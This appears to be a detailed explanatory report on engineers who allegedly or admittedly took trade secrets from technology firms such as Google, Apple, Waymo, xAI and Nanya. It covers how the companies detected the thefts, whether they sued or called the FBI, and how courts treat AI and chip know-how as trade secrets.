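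CERT's timing data are more than 13 years old, and engineers now work from home and use personal cloud accounts far more than they did then. There are too few recent cases to calculate a new percentage. Levandowski and Zhang did most of their known copying within 60 days of leaving, but Ding did not. Wang allegedly copied at least four of his six items within that period.

A companion paper, *Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013), examined 29 cases of theft meant to benefit an organisation abroad and found that most insiders stole shortly before resigning or taking another position. In 27 of the cases, the insider tried to hide the theft, for instance by deleting files or lying in an exit interview. Late-night activity was a poor indicator, since 14 of the 20 cases with a known time of day involved theft only during working hours and just one involved theft only outside them.

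### How many alerts would be false

Suppose 1,000 engineers leave a company and 10 of them take secrets. Suppose also that the company has a rule, based on warning signs, that flags 80% of the takers and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. These numbers are all assumptions, and nobody knows the real values.

The rule flags 8 of the 10 takers and 10% of the 990 other leavers, which is 99 people. Only 8 of the 107 alerts are true, or about 7.5%. That share depends heavily on how common theft is. If 50 of the 1,000 took secrets, the same rule would produce 40 true alerts out of 135, or about 30%.

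It is generous to assume that a rule would catch 80% of takers. A rule based on foreign travel would work much less well, since engineers with relatives abroad often visit them, and new parents often want the grandparents to meet the baby. If we again assume figures, and say that 60% of takers and 30% of other leavers had recently been abroad, a travel rule would flag 303 people to find 6 takers, so about 98% of those flagged would have taken nothing.

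Nationality is an even weaker warning sign, because it does not change in the years before a theft. Collins and colleagues found that 22 of their 29 cases were meant to benefit an organisation in the insider's country of birth, but they had selected the cases because the beneficiary was foreign, and their sample included no honest engineers. It therefore cannot show what share of engineers born abroad steal anything. A nationality rule also raises objections to ethnic profiling, and one based on links to China would have missed Levandowski.

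File activity is better evidence because it is much more closely tied to the theft, and an employer can compare it with the person's past behaviour. Zhang's trip to China meant little, but thousands of database entries in a weekend, while he was on leave and about to resign, were hard to explain. Suppose a reviewer reads the file logs of the 107 people flagged by the original rule, recognises 6 of the 8 takers and wrongly suspects 5 of the 99 others.

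| Method (assumed accuracy) | Takers flagged | Others flagged | Share of alerts that are true | Takers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel abroad | 6 | 297 | 2% | 4 |
| Warning-sign rule | 8 | 99 | 7.5% | 2 |
| The same rule, then file logs | 6 | 5 | 55% | 4 |

Eleven people is few enough to investigate each case properly, but the company now misses four takers instead of two. Results on real logs might also be worse, because honest leavers copy things too, such as payslips, family photos and samples of their own work, and tend to do it in the same few weeks.

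Moore and colleagues recommended that checks start when an employee resigns. Human resources would tell the IT staff whenever someone with access to valuable material was leaving, the IT staff would review that person's logs, and the people responsible for the data would help decide what to do about anything suspicious. They also insisted on treating leavers consistently. A company that checks everyone who had access doesn't need to use a person's birthplace or holiday to guess whether they are a risk.

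This would probably have worked on Wang, and on Zhang and Levandowski if the reviewer looked back far enough. It fits Ding's case poorly, because he began uploading files 19 months before he resigned and uploaded the last of the alleged secrets nearly eight months before he resigned. A review of his final 60 days would have covered the 66 files he uploaded in December 2023, which Google had already noticed, but none of the alleged secrets. Moore and colleagues also assumed that most of the harm comes after an insider leaves, but Ding was using his work at Google to pitch to investors while the company was still paying him.

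## How the companies found out

Google learned about Ding's pitch from an outsider, about five weeks after he gave it. In three of the other American cases, the first sign also came from a person: a supervisor in one Apple case, a colleague in another, and a supplier who sent an email to the wrong company in the third. Security software first flagged Samaneh Ghandali, and Apple identified Wang through a review of old access logs.

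### Time from taking to discovery

Each lag below runs from the first known taking to when the employer knew, or had strong reason to think, that somebody had taken material. The entries for Wang, Chen, Ghandali, Yeh and Alfozan are allegations. The last two engineers come from separate cases about hidden devices.

| Engineer | First known taking | What led to discovery | Discovery | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
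| Weibao Wang | August 2016 | Apple's review of database access logs | May 2018 | About 21 months |
| Linwei Ding | 21 May 2022 | Outside tip, then a search of Google's logs | 29 December 2023 | 19 months |
| Anthony Levandowski | October 2015 | Supplier's misdirected email, then forensic work | December 2016 to February 2017 | 14–16 months |
| Jizhong Chen | Soon after June 2018 | Colleague who saw him taking photographs | 11 January 2019 | Up to 7 months |
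| Xiaolang Zhang | 28 April 2018 (files) | Supervisor's suspicion at a resignation meeting | 2 May 2018 | 4 days |
| Samaneh Ghandali | Before August 2023 | Alert from Google's security systems | August 2023 | Unclear |
| Yeh Yen-wei (Nanya) | 28 March 2026 | Wireless signals from a hidden camera | By mid-August 2026 | Under 5 months |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan (OpenAI) | After joining in July 2025 | Staff found a recorder | 30 September 2026 | At most 15 months |

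Three of the five measurable American lags are longer than a year. The true lags may be longer, because an employer can only date the copying it finds.

Apple discovered Zhang's copying within four days, but he copied the files on the last weekend before he resigned, so there was little time for a delay. He had taken the two circuit boards and the server more than a month before Apple questioned him, and Apple does not appear to have noticed they were missing until he admitted taking them.

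### The upload Google noticed

Google's security team took an interest in Ding in early December 2023, after he uploaded 66 files from his work computer to his second personal Drive account. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, according to The Wire China, so the team worried that he was about to leave and recruit his colleagues.

Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned Ding by video on 8 December. Ding said he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work at Google. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. Ding's badge records for that day suggested he was there, because his intern had scanned the badge. Google's investigators did not look at the footage of the entrance until 29 December.

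Ding then signed a "self-deletion affidavit", stating that he had searched all his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public information from his job. Fuller closed the case. Google already had logs of the earlier uploads of more than 1,000 files to Ding's other account, and a search of his history would have found them. It is hard to see why Fuller, having just caught Ding sending company files to a personal account, did not check whether he had done it before.

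Ding's new company was no secret in Beijing by the time Fuller asked him about outside work. MiraclePlus had published a write-up of its investor event 13 days earlier, on 25 November, presumably in Chinese. It included a biography of Ding that mentioned the computing platform he had built at Google.

Ding resigned on 26 December. Two days later he tried to open many documents on Google's internal site, and the system refused him some of them, but this set off no alarm. That night someone outside the company, whose identity is not public, told Google about his presentation in Beijing. Within an hour Google suspended Ding's network access, and its investigators then searched his activity logs. They found hundreds of uploads, many with file names that matched internal codenames for Google's most advanced AI chips.

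### Why the earlier uploads raised no alarm

Google's WebProtect tool flagged suspicious transfers using contextual information in a document, such as its authors' Google identifiers or the internal folder it came from. Ding pasted text and screenshots into Apple Notes and exported the notes as PDFs, which created new files without that information. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, explained this at the trial.

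Prosecutors treated Ding's cut-and-paste method as a trick, and *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) reported testimony that he had evaded Google's systems this way. But Ding had kept his work notes in the same app since he joined in 2019, three years before the first upload, so he may have evaded the software by luck.

The codenames in the file names were a better clue than the missing identifiers. A filter that searched for codenames in uploads to personal accounts might have caught Ding in May 2022. It would also have flagged some engineers who had put their own notes in the wrong account, but someone could have checked those cases by asking the engineers.

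The volume of data made detection difficult. Google's logs captured about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and the software that tracked uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day, or about two billion over the 346 days between Ding's first and last uploads of alleged secrets. If each of his 1,255 documents counted as one event, they made up roughly one in every 1.7 million events. That ratio overstates the difficulty, because most of the other events were presumably not uploads of PDFs to personal accounts.

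Google's check for impossible locations should have been easier to get right. In December 2023 Ding's laptop had a Chinese IP address while someone used his badge to open a door in California, which is almost exactly the example the U.S. Department of Justice used to explain the system in the superseding indictment. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the discrepancy. It is unclear whether the system generated no signal or the staff did not act on one. Google also automatically limited network access for employees who travelled to China, but Ding still uploaded files from there on 2 December.

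Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, called Google's insider-threat security "horrific". That seems a fair description of the decision to close the case on 8 December, but a harsh one of the failure to catch the 2022 uploads, which were hard to spot without hindsight.

### Suspicion at Apple

Zhang's supervisor thought he was being evasive at the resignation meeting on 30 April 2018 and asked a representative of Apple's New Product Security team to join them. Zhang handed over two iPhones and a MacBook at the end of the meeting. Apple immediately disabled his badge and network access and told him staff would walk him off campus.

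The next day, as Proudfoot describes in the complaint, Apple began three checks at the same time. The team that oversaw the project's databases reviewed his past activity, a security attorney went through his badge records and the camera footage, and forensic staff examined his devices. The database records showed bulk searches and targeted downloads in the days before he resigned.

Apple called Zhang back for an interview on 2 May. He at first denied visiting the campus during his paternity leave or taking anything. When the interviewers told him they knew he had been there on the evening of Saturday 28 April, he admitted it, and then admitted taking the data. He also said that colleagues had shown him a proprietary chip that evening, though apparently none of them had reported seeing him.

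Apple kept good records, but its inquiry began with a supervisor's impression of a conversation with Zhang. If Zhang had lied more convincingly or had not mentioned XPeng, Apple might have accepted his resignation and his explanation about his mother.

In the same month, Apple reviewed the logs that led it to Wang. Wang had worked on the same project as Zhang, so the Zhang inquiry may have prompted a wider check, but this is only a guess based on the dates.

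Chen's colleague reported him to Apple's Global Security division after seeing him take photographs at work. Chen said the pictures were to support his applications for other jobs within Apple, according to the South China Morning Post. Zhang had given a similar reason for taking the circuit boards. Chen let investigators search his personal phone and computer. Besides the backup of his work computer, they found photographs of his screen, Business Insider reported, and some showed a label with his name on it, which made it difficult to dispute whose screen it was.

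SiliconANGLE reported that Chen allegedly began taking photographs almost as soon as Apple hired him. If so, he took them for about half a year before anyone reported him, in a building that only 1,200 people could enter.

### The misdirected email

On 13 December 2016, a supplier of lidar components copied Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, on an email about a circuit board. The attachments included machine drawings of a board for Uber, Fortune (2017) reported, and Waymo thought the design was strikingly similar to its own. Levandowski had resigned almost 11 months earlier. Uber had announced in August that it would buy his start-up, shortly after he received his last multimillion-dollar payment from Google, according to a Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2017) timeline.

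In its complaint against Uber, filed in February 2017, Waymo combined the email with evidence of what Levandowski had done on his work laptop before leaving, because the email alone did not show that he had copied anything. Two boards can look alike because an engineer remembered how he built the last one, or because both teams had the same problem to solve.

*Uber Waymo Preliminary Injunction*, the judge's order in the civil case, gives the forensic timeline. On 11 December 2015 Levandowski installed TortoiseSVN, the software employees needed to reach the engineering server, and used it to download 9.7 gigabytes, including 2 gigabytes from the lidar folders. Three days later he attached a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours. On 18 December he wiped the laptop by reformatting it and installing a new operating system. In January 2016 he exported six more documents from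 Google Drive to a personal device.

Wiping the laptop did not destroy the evidence, presumably because Google kept records of the activity elsewhere. But those records track the files only as far as the portable device. The claim that the server files went onto Levandowski's personal laptop comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's criminal indictment, two years later. The indictment also lists at least 20 files that he downloaded from Google Drive directly to the personal laptop, starting in about October 2015, so the server download was not the first time he took files.

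The two sides disputed the date of discovery. Uber and its co-defendants argued that Waymo had failed to limit its own losses. Waymo replied that it had sued within weeks of getting evidence of misappropriation, meaning the email, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*. A late date helped Waymo's case, so the true lag may be shorter than 14 to 16 months. There was an earlier clue on 5 January 2016, when Levandowski told a colleague named Droz that he planned to "replicate" Waymo's lidar.

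### An alert that did not end the taking

Google's software was more effective at detecting Samaneh Ghandali's conduct than Ding's, and Google cut off her access in August 2023. She then signed an affidavit stating that she had not shared Google's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

Prosecutors say the affidavit was false. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, she and Khosravi began searching online for ways to delete communications and looked up how long a phone company keeps messages "to print out for court". The alleged photographing of screens followed. Google could close her account but could not control copies already on someone's phone. The department's announcement mentions no alert at Khosravi's employer.

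Google thus ended both its 2023 inquiries, into Ghandali and Ding, after the suspect signed an affidavit. Ding's was false, and Ghandali's allegedly was too. Such an affidavit does an honest employee no harm and can help prosecutors if it turns out to be untrue, but it relies entirely on the person who took the files to give them back.

### Cameras and recorders

Yeh Yen-wei, a senior engineer at the Taiwanese DRAM memory chip maker Nanya Technology, allegedly hid a 360-degree action camera among snacks to get it past the security checks. Tom's Hardware's *Engineer used 360-degree cam hidden in bag of snacks* reports that he entered restricted offices late at night or early in the morning on 28 March, 4 April and 5 April 2026. He allegedly logged in with his own account, opened research documents on Nanya's virtual machines and filmed them, copying 32 files in all. A virtual machine runs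 on the company's servers and sends the user only a picture of the screen, which may be why he needed a camera.

Nanya's IT security staff traced Yeh through the camera's Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals, which he had forgotten to turn off. Without those signals, the best evidence would probably have been the record of him opening process documents in the middle of the night after he had resigned. Prosecutors in Taiwan have indicted him.

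A recorder hidden in a meeting room is even harder to detect from computer records, because conversations aren't logged. OpenAI staff found one on 30 September 2026 behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, of plugging it into a USB port there, according to *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026). Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* adds that he allegedly hid it inside toilet paper.

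Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. The trial starts on 20 January 2027 before Judge Chhabria, who also tried Ding. Prosecutors have said that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with espionage. OpenAI has said it found no proof that he took source code or customer data.

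### Prevention, alerts and later searches

Prevention failed in all these cases, but that is partly because attempts that a company blocks outright are seldom prosecuted. Apple had strict controls on who could learn about its self-driving project. An employee needed a sponsor who already knew about it, a business justification and an administrator's approval. Zhang also attended secrecy training, which covered the rule against giving family members access to project information. The controls kept out people who had no business reason for access, but they didn't stop Zhang because they were designed to let in employees like him.

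Controls seem to have made it slower to take secrets. Chen, Yeh, Ghandali and Khosravi all allegedly resorted to taking photographs, which takes much longer than copying files. This helps the employer, but a rival may need only a few dozen well-chosen pages.

The easiest preventive step is to cut off access when an employee resigns. Apple cut off Zhang's before he left the meeting, but Google left Ding's open for two days, until the tip arrived, and Yeh could still open Nanya's research documents more than six weeks after resigning. The drawback of cutting off access immediately is that most people who give notice are honest and have work to hand over. It also did not stop Zhang, and would not have stopped Levandowski, because both had finished copying before they resigned.

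Companies have a mixed record of detecting theft as it happens. Google's systems caught Ghandali, and caught Ding's upload of 2 December within six days. Nanya traced the camera, and TSMC has credited its own monitoring with exposing the 2-nanometre group. But Google missed Ding's earlier uploads for a year, and there is no sign that any alert went off while Levandowski, Zhang or Wang was copying. An alert also helps only if somebody follows it up properly, as the 8 December interview showed.

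Searching old logs worked far better than the other methods. Once Apple suspected Zhang, it took about two days to learn most of what he had done, and Google found Ding's uploads within days of the tip. The method worked on Levandowski a year after the event, even though his laptop had been wiped. But a company needs a suspect before it can search, and in these cases the name usually came from luck or a suspicious colleague. By then, someone else may have had the files for a year.

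### What logs prove in court

Of the six American cases, only Ding's went to a criminal trial. The jurors convicted him after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They told Miller that they based the verdict on the kind of information he took and how he took it (*US jurors convict former Google engineer based on data taken*, 2026).

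The records mattered more because the jury never heard what Ding had told the FBI. In an interview on 6 January 2024, he said that he took confidential notes only for his career. The agents had not read him his rights, and a judge ruled the interview inadmissible. Prosecutors could still use the logs of his uploads and later deletions.

A log entry links an action to an account, a device or a badge, but an investigator still has to establish who was using it. Ding's badge record was false on three days, and it took camera footage to correct it. A log entry also doesn't show that the action was wrong. Zhang was allowed to open Apple's databases, so the spike in his activity showed only that he was using them more than usual. The AirDrop records and the files on his wife's laptop showed that the material had left Apple.

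Logs are weakest as evidence of why someone took files, and in Ding's case their precise dates helped the defence. Prosecutors could date his uploads of Google's secrets to between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, but their evidence of plans to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. Courthouse News reported that Judge Chhabria told them it was very hard to infer an intent in April from what Ding did in September or October. When he later set aside the espionage convictions, he found no indication that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reported that he did not doubt Ding had taken the secrets.

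## Calling the FBI or suing

A company that finds that an engineer has taken its files can settle privately, sue, make a criminal referral (report the suspected crime to the FBI or prosecutors), or combine these. Prosecutors filed their complaint against Chen 11 days after a colleague saw him taking photographs at Apple. Two months later, Tesla instead sued one of its engineers, whom it accused of taking self-driving code.

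### The first days

The company's first job is to preserve the evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporting Intellectual Property Crime* (2018), a guide for victims, advises companies to record every step of their investigation and collect the access logs and confidentiality agreements. Forensic staff should work on a copy of the suspect's computer so that nobody can accuse the company of altering the original.

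Many companies then ask for the files back. Google did a mild version of this when it obtained affidavits from Ding and Samaneh Ghandali. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, obtained a fuller admission from Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. It accuses him of uploading its source code to a personal account on 25 July 2025. In August, after receiving a demand letter, Li admitted taking the code in a handwritten document, with a criminal defence lawyer present, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*. But xAI also alleges that he changed important passwords after the letter arrived and later claimed not to remember the new ones.

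The U.S. Department of Justice wants companies to report a theft right away, partly because a demand letter warns the suspect. Agents can use search warrants and undercover work, and can quickly preserve digital evidence in more than 80 countries. Evidence can disappear long before the legal deadlines. Prosecutors usually have five years from the crime to bring charges, and a company has three years from when it discovered the theft, or should have, to sue under federal law.

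### Suit and referral compared

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court and uses the same definition of a trade secret as the criminal law. Companies can add claims under state law, some of which don't require a trade secret. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Li combined a federal trade secret claim with claims for breach of his confidentiality agreement, violation of California's computer access law and fraud. The contract claim could still succeed if a judge decides that some of the files were not secret.

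| | Civil suit | Criminal referral |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The company can settle or drop the case | Prosecutors can decline it, or continue against the company's wishes |
| Speed | A restraining order can take days; a trial usually takes a year or more | Agents may search within days, or never |
| Burden of proof | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Cost to the company | Lawyers and experts, sometimes millions of dollars | Staff time and legal advice; the government pays for the prosecution |
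| Search powers | Document requests, sworn questioning and, in extraordinary cases, seizure without warning | Search warrants, undercover work and help from foreign police |
| Remedies | Return of files, limits on the engineer's work, and damages, which a court can triple for wilful and malicious theft | Prison, fines, restitution and confiscation |
| Publicity | The complaint is usually public from the first day | The inquiry may stay secret, but charges usually bring a press release |
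| Risk to the secret | The company must describe it to the defendant, who may be a rival | Prosecutors must prove it to a jury |

The FBI sometimes acts as quickly as a lawsuit would. Its agents interviewed Ding eight days after Google found his earlier uploads. But Google could not have forced the FBI to act, whereas a company that sues can ask a court for an emergency order on the day it files.

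### What prosecutors weigh

Of the five factors in the Justice Department's charging policy, the effectiveness of a civil suit is the biggest problem for a company that has good lawyers and wants a prosecution. But the department tells prosecutors not to base their decision solely on whether the victim can sue. Victims of trade secret theft almost always can, so there would be hardly any prosecutions if that were enough to turn a case down.

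In practice, prosecutors may be less willing to take these cases. In 2014 the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote that limited budgets, the complexity of the cases and the likelihood that the victim would sue influence prosecutors, among other things. Later accounts describe more interest. Farella Braun + Martel's *3 Trends in Criminal Trade Secret Prosecution*, from about 2019, noted a growing willingness to bring cases with no foreign actor. Law360's *When Trade Secret Litigation And Criminal Law Collide* (2025) described the department as still committed to trade secret cases while it cut back on other white-collar enforcement. These accounts are modest evidence, because law firms that defend such cases have some reason to tell clients that prosecutions are increasing.

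A company can make its case easier to accept by gathering some of the information itself. The checklist in the victims' guide covers how many employees could open the material, whether the documents were marked confidential, and whether the company holds exit interviews. It also includes an estimate of the secret's value, based on its development cost, purchase price or market value.

These answers can hurt the company in later litigation. The U.S. Department of Justice warns that the other side may be able to obtain a victim's written statements, even emails to agents. An executive who picks a huge number to interest the FBI may have to defend it under oath.

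### Keeping the secret in court

Companies worry that a trial will make public what the engineer took. In a criminal case, the judge must make whatever orders are necessary and appropriate to keep trade secrets confidential, within the ordinary rules of procedure and evidence. The owner can explain under seal why the information should stay secret, and prosecutors can appeal immediately if the judge orders its disclosure. The defendant still sees the evidence, but an engineer who took the files has usually read them already.

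The risk of exposing secrets is greater in a civil suit against a competitor. Courts often restrict the most sensitive documents to outside lawyers and experts, but the plaintiff has to identify its secrets clearly enough for the defendant to respond. When xAI separately sued OpenAI, Judge Rita Lin suggested borrowing controls on evidence-gathering from patent cases, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge weighs staying discovery in xAI suit against OpenAI* (2026).

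Such orders protect trade secrets but not a company's reputation for security. Google's chip designs may have stayed confidential during Ding's trial, but anyone following it could learn how he got past Google's monitoring software by pasting text into a notes app.

### Waymo's suit and the judge's referral

Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, ten weeks after the supplier's misdirected email. Waymo did not name Levandowski as a defendant, but he invoked the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination and refused to testify or hand over documents. In May the judge, William Alsup, ordered Uber to keep him off lidar work and to return the files. Alsup also referred the matter to federal prosecutors but took no position on whether they should charge anyone. Uber fired Levandowski later that month for failing to cooperate.

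The criminal inquiry then helped Waymo. In November 2017 prosecutors told Alsup about a letter, written for a former Uber security employee, which alleged that Uber had a team collecting competitors' secrets. Uber had not given Waymo the letter. Alsup postponed the trial from December to February so Waymo could investigate.

Waymo and Uber settled in February 2018, on the fifth day of the trial. Waymo received Uber shares worth about $245 million and a promise that Uber would not use Waymo's confidential technology. A grand jury indicted Levandowski 18 months later, and the criminal case ended in a prison sentence. By then Waymo had long had what it wanted from Uber, and it could not have called off the prosecution.

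Waymo also had the advantage of suing a company, Uber, that could pay. Levandowski, by contrast, filed for bankruptcy in March 2020, on the day a court confirmed a December 2019 arbitration award ordering him to pay Google $179 million.

### Tesla and Intel sue individuals

In March 2019, Tesla sued Guangzhi Cao, who had worked on Autopilot, its driver-assistance software. Tesla alleged that he had copied Autopilot source code to a personal iCloud account before joining XPeng, the Chinese carmaker that Zhang had also planned to join. Cao admitted uploading the code but denied giving it to XPeng. He settled in April 2021 and paid Tesla an undisclosed sum.

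Prosecutors do not appear to have charged Cao, but Zhang, who had been heading for the same company with files from a similar project, was convicted. Tesla may have preferred to handle the matter itself, or prosecutors may have thought Tesla's evidence was weaker. The contrast suggests that a trade-secret dispute over an employee's move to a Chinese company does not automatically lead to a criminal case.

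Intel's suit is more recent and has made less progress. On 7 July 2025, Intel told Jinfeng Luo, a software engineer who had worked there for nearly 11 years, that his job would end on 31 July, according to Security Boulevard's *Intel Sues Ex-Employee It Claims Stole 18,000 Company Files* (2025). Luo allegedly connected a network storage device and copied almost 18,000 files, according to PC Gamer's *Intel is suing an ex-employee of 11 years*. Many had Intel's own labels, such as "top secret", which are not government classifications.

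Intel sued on 31 October, three months after Luo left. It wants $250,000 and a court order protecting the information, according to TweakTown's *Intel's former staffer accused of stealing 18,000 'Top Secret' files*. Legal fees could easily use up the money, so Intel presumably cares more about the order.

TweakTown also described Luo as missing, but *Former Intel Engineer Fights Trade Secret Suit* (Lidgett, 2026) reported that he had asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Intel had not properly notified him and that he responded promptly once he found out. That March 2026 request is the latest step covered in Law360's *Intel Corporation v. Luo* (2025). A company that sues must find the defendant and deliver the papers correctly, without the FBI's help, before it can get much further.

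### Li faces both at once

Li sold about $7 million of xAI stock and quit three days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). He had accepted a job at OpenAI. On 27 August 2025, FBI agents searched his home, car and hotel room and took three phones, several computers and a flash drive, according to Li's court filings, cited in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. xAI sued the next day. The timing suggests that xAI may already have spoken to the FBI.

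Judge Lin granted a restraining order on 2 September, five days after the suit began. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Li had three business days to surrender his devices and accounts for examination, supply the passwords and list everywhere he had kept xAI's confidential information. He had to answer written questions within seven days and sit for sworn questioning within ten. He could not work on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its information was gone.

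An employer could not get all of this by asking, and a criminal court would not normally order a suspect to provide it. This was a problem for Li, whose lawyer accepted there would be an order but worried that parts of it would force Li to incriminate himself and that others would require access to electronics the authorities had seized, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

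The objection has some force because a company can usually pass whatever it learns in a civil suit to prosecutors, unless a court forbids it. A list of the places where Li had stored files would have been very useful to the FBI. The company learns much less from prosecutors because grand jury evidence is secret, although a conviction or guilty plea would make its civil case far easier.

Jurors in a civil case may hold a defendant's silence against the defendant, which jurors in a criminal trial must not do. Defendants in this position often ask for a stay, which pauses the civil suit until the criminal case is over. Judges do not have to grant one, but they are more inclined to after an indictment. A stay could delay the company's suit for years, since Zhang's prosecution lasted more than five.

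Lin chose a compromise on 9 September. Li had to attend the questioning but could invoke the Fifth Amendment one question at a time, and xAI could immediately start seeking evidence from other people and companies. Lin scheduled a hearing on a longer-lasting injunction for 2 December 2025. Its outcome has not been prominently reported, and no charge against Li appears to be public.

### A quick order weakens a bigger suit

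Soon after the restraining order, OpenAI withdrew Li's job offer, so he never started work there. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI as well, accusing it of obtaining secrets through Li and other recruits. But it was hard for xAI to argue that OpenAI had used Li's files when xAI had helped to keep him out. Beck Reed Riden sees a tension between protecting the secret quickly and suing the new employer later.

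Lin dismissed the OpenAI suit in February 2026. She wrote that xAI might have claims against a couple of former employees but had no plausible claim against OpenAI, as heise online's *No plausible claim* reported. When xAI asked for six months to investigate, she replied that it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). She dismissed the amended suit for good on 15 June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

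A company that sues can demand a rival's internal records only if the court doesn't dismiss its complaint, but it may need those records to write a complaint that survives. Waymo avoided this problem because a supplier accidentally sent it Uber's drawings. The FBI can get records with a search warrant if agents can show probable cause. Suing too early can also be expensive. OpenAI argued that xAI had sued in bad faith, and a finding of bad faith would allow the court to make xAI pay OpenAI's legal fees, though courts rarely do this.

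### Reasons to stay silent

It can be sensible for a company not to sue or call the FBI. If an engineer returns the files and nobody else has seen them, a lawsuit may cost more than the theft did, and customers and competitors would learn from it that the company lost control of its work. A referral to the FBI can tie up senior engineers as witnesses for years. Some suspicious downloads also turn out to be innocent, and it would be terrible for an honest employee to learn of the company's doubts from an FBI visit.

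A company has the most reason to call the FBI when it cannot tell where the files went, because only the authorities can search a home for copies. Also, if the company settles privately, the engineer's next employer gets no warning.

Nobody has a reliable count of how often companies keep quiet about a theft instead of suing or reporting it to the authorities. *What the DOJ Annual Reports Reveal* (Canter and Parker, 2022) reviews the annual reports that the Justice Department has published on its intellectual property work since 2009, but those reports describe what the government did. A survey would depend on companies revealing thefts they had decided not to disclose.

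## Proving that machine-learning know-how is a trade secret

In a criminal case, prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the engineer took a trade secret. Ding's lawyers fought hardest on this point. They agreed that he had taken notes and started a business in China, but told the jury that the 105 Google documents in the case were not secret, that Google had not protected them properly, and that they had no value of their own. If any one of these was true of a document, it was not a trade secret.

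### Which AI material can qualify

Source code and a list of failed experiments can both qualify as trade secrets, but they are not equally easy to prove. The table is a rough guide. Ding's jury considered only documents about chips, networking and software, so the main American prosecutions have not tested the table's rows on code, weights, training recipes and negative results.

| Material | Why it might qualify | Main difficulty |
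|---|---|---|
| Design documents | They explain how a system works in a form that others can follow | Patents or papers may already disclose part of the contents |
| Source code | Outsiders rarely see it, and copying is easy to show | Much of it may be open-source or routine |
| Chip designs | They take years and a lot of money to produce | A competitor can lawfully take apart a chip it has bought |
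| Model weights | Training costs a great deal, and users see only the model's answers | Once a company publishes its weights, they are no longer secret |
| Training recipes | A good one saves a competitor many experiments | Researchers publish similar methods and remember their own |
| Negative results | A competitor can avoid paying for the same failures | It is hard to put a price on a mistake that someone did not make |
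| General skill | It doesn't, because it belongs to the engineer | |

The law firm Beck Reed Riden lists proprietary training data, novel architecture choices and non-public source code as material the law can protect. It also warns, citing the law professors Camilla Hrdy and John Villasenor, that AI companies tend to claim too much. A company cannot simply assert that whatever its algorithm does is a trade secret.

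The line between a training recipe and general skill is probably the hardest to draw. An engineer who has trained several large models learns to sense when a run is about to go wrong, and can use that skill at any employer. A table of the exact settings one company used for its latest model may be a trade secret if the company has kept it private. Most of what engineers know falls in between, such as a rough memory that one method worked better than another.

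### The seven categories charged against Ding

Prosecutors sorted the 105 documents into seven categories and charged each category as one count of theft. The descriptions below condense those in the U.S. Department of Justice's superseding indictment. A SmartNIC is a network card that takes over work from a server's main processor.

| Category | Subject | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TPU chip | Instruction sets, protocols, internal specifications and implementation details for its four main components |
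| 2 | TPU systems | Design, performance and operation of the chips and of the machines and systems built from them |
| 3 | TPU software | Design documents for software that managed the chips, let them communicate and gave them work |
| 4 | GPU systems | Design, performance and operation of Google's custom GPU machines and systems |
| 5 | GPU software | Design documents for software that let GPUs communicate and gave them work |
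| 6 | SmartNIC chip component | Specifications for a part that moves large amounts of data quickly across a network |
| 7 | SmartNIC software | Design documents for Google's networking software on the card |

All seven categories consist of designs and descriptions, and the software categories cover design documents rather than code. Prosecutors were therefore trying to protect Google's written know-how about making thousands of chips work together.

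### Secrecy

Ding's lawyers argued that much of this technology was already public in Google's own patents. Anything a patent discloses is no longer secret, but a patent can describe an idea without giving the product's internal specifications or performance figures. Prosecutors called an MIT computer science professor to help show that the technology was non-public and extremely valuable, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

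Published research raises the same problem. Many people credit "Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 paper by Google researchers, with starting the AI boom, and anyone may use the method it describes. Google's later work on running models that use this method across its own data centres can still be secret. An expert witness therefore has to separate what the field already knew from what it didn't in each document, which is slow when there are 105 of them.

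Customers rented time on Google's TPU chips through Google Cloud, which helped the prosecution. They could measure a chip's speed but could not dismantle it, so lawful reverse engineering would have revealed much less than it would about, for example, a lidar sensor on a car that anyone can buy.

The GPU categories were harder to prove in one respect, because Google bought its GPUs from another company and competitors could buy GPUs too. Google's secrets had to be in the machines it built around them, how it connected thousands of them, and the software that ran the system. A novel combination of known parts can be a trade secret. The natural defence is to show the jury that each part is familiar, so prosecutors need a witness who can explain what was new about the combination.

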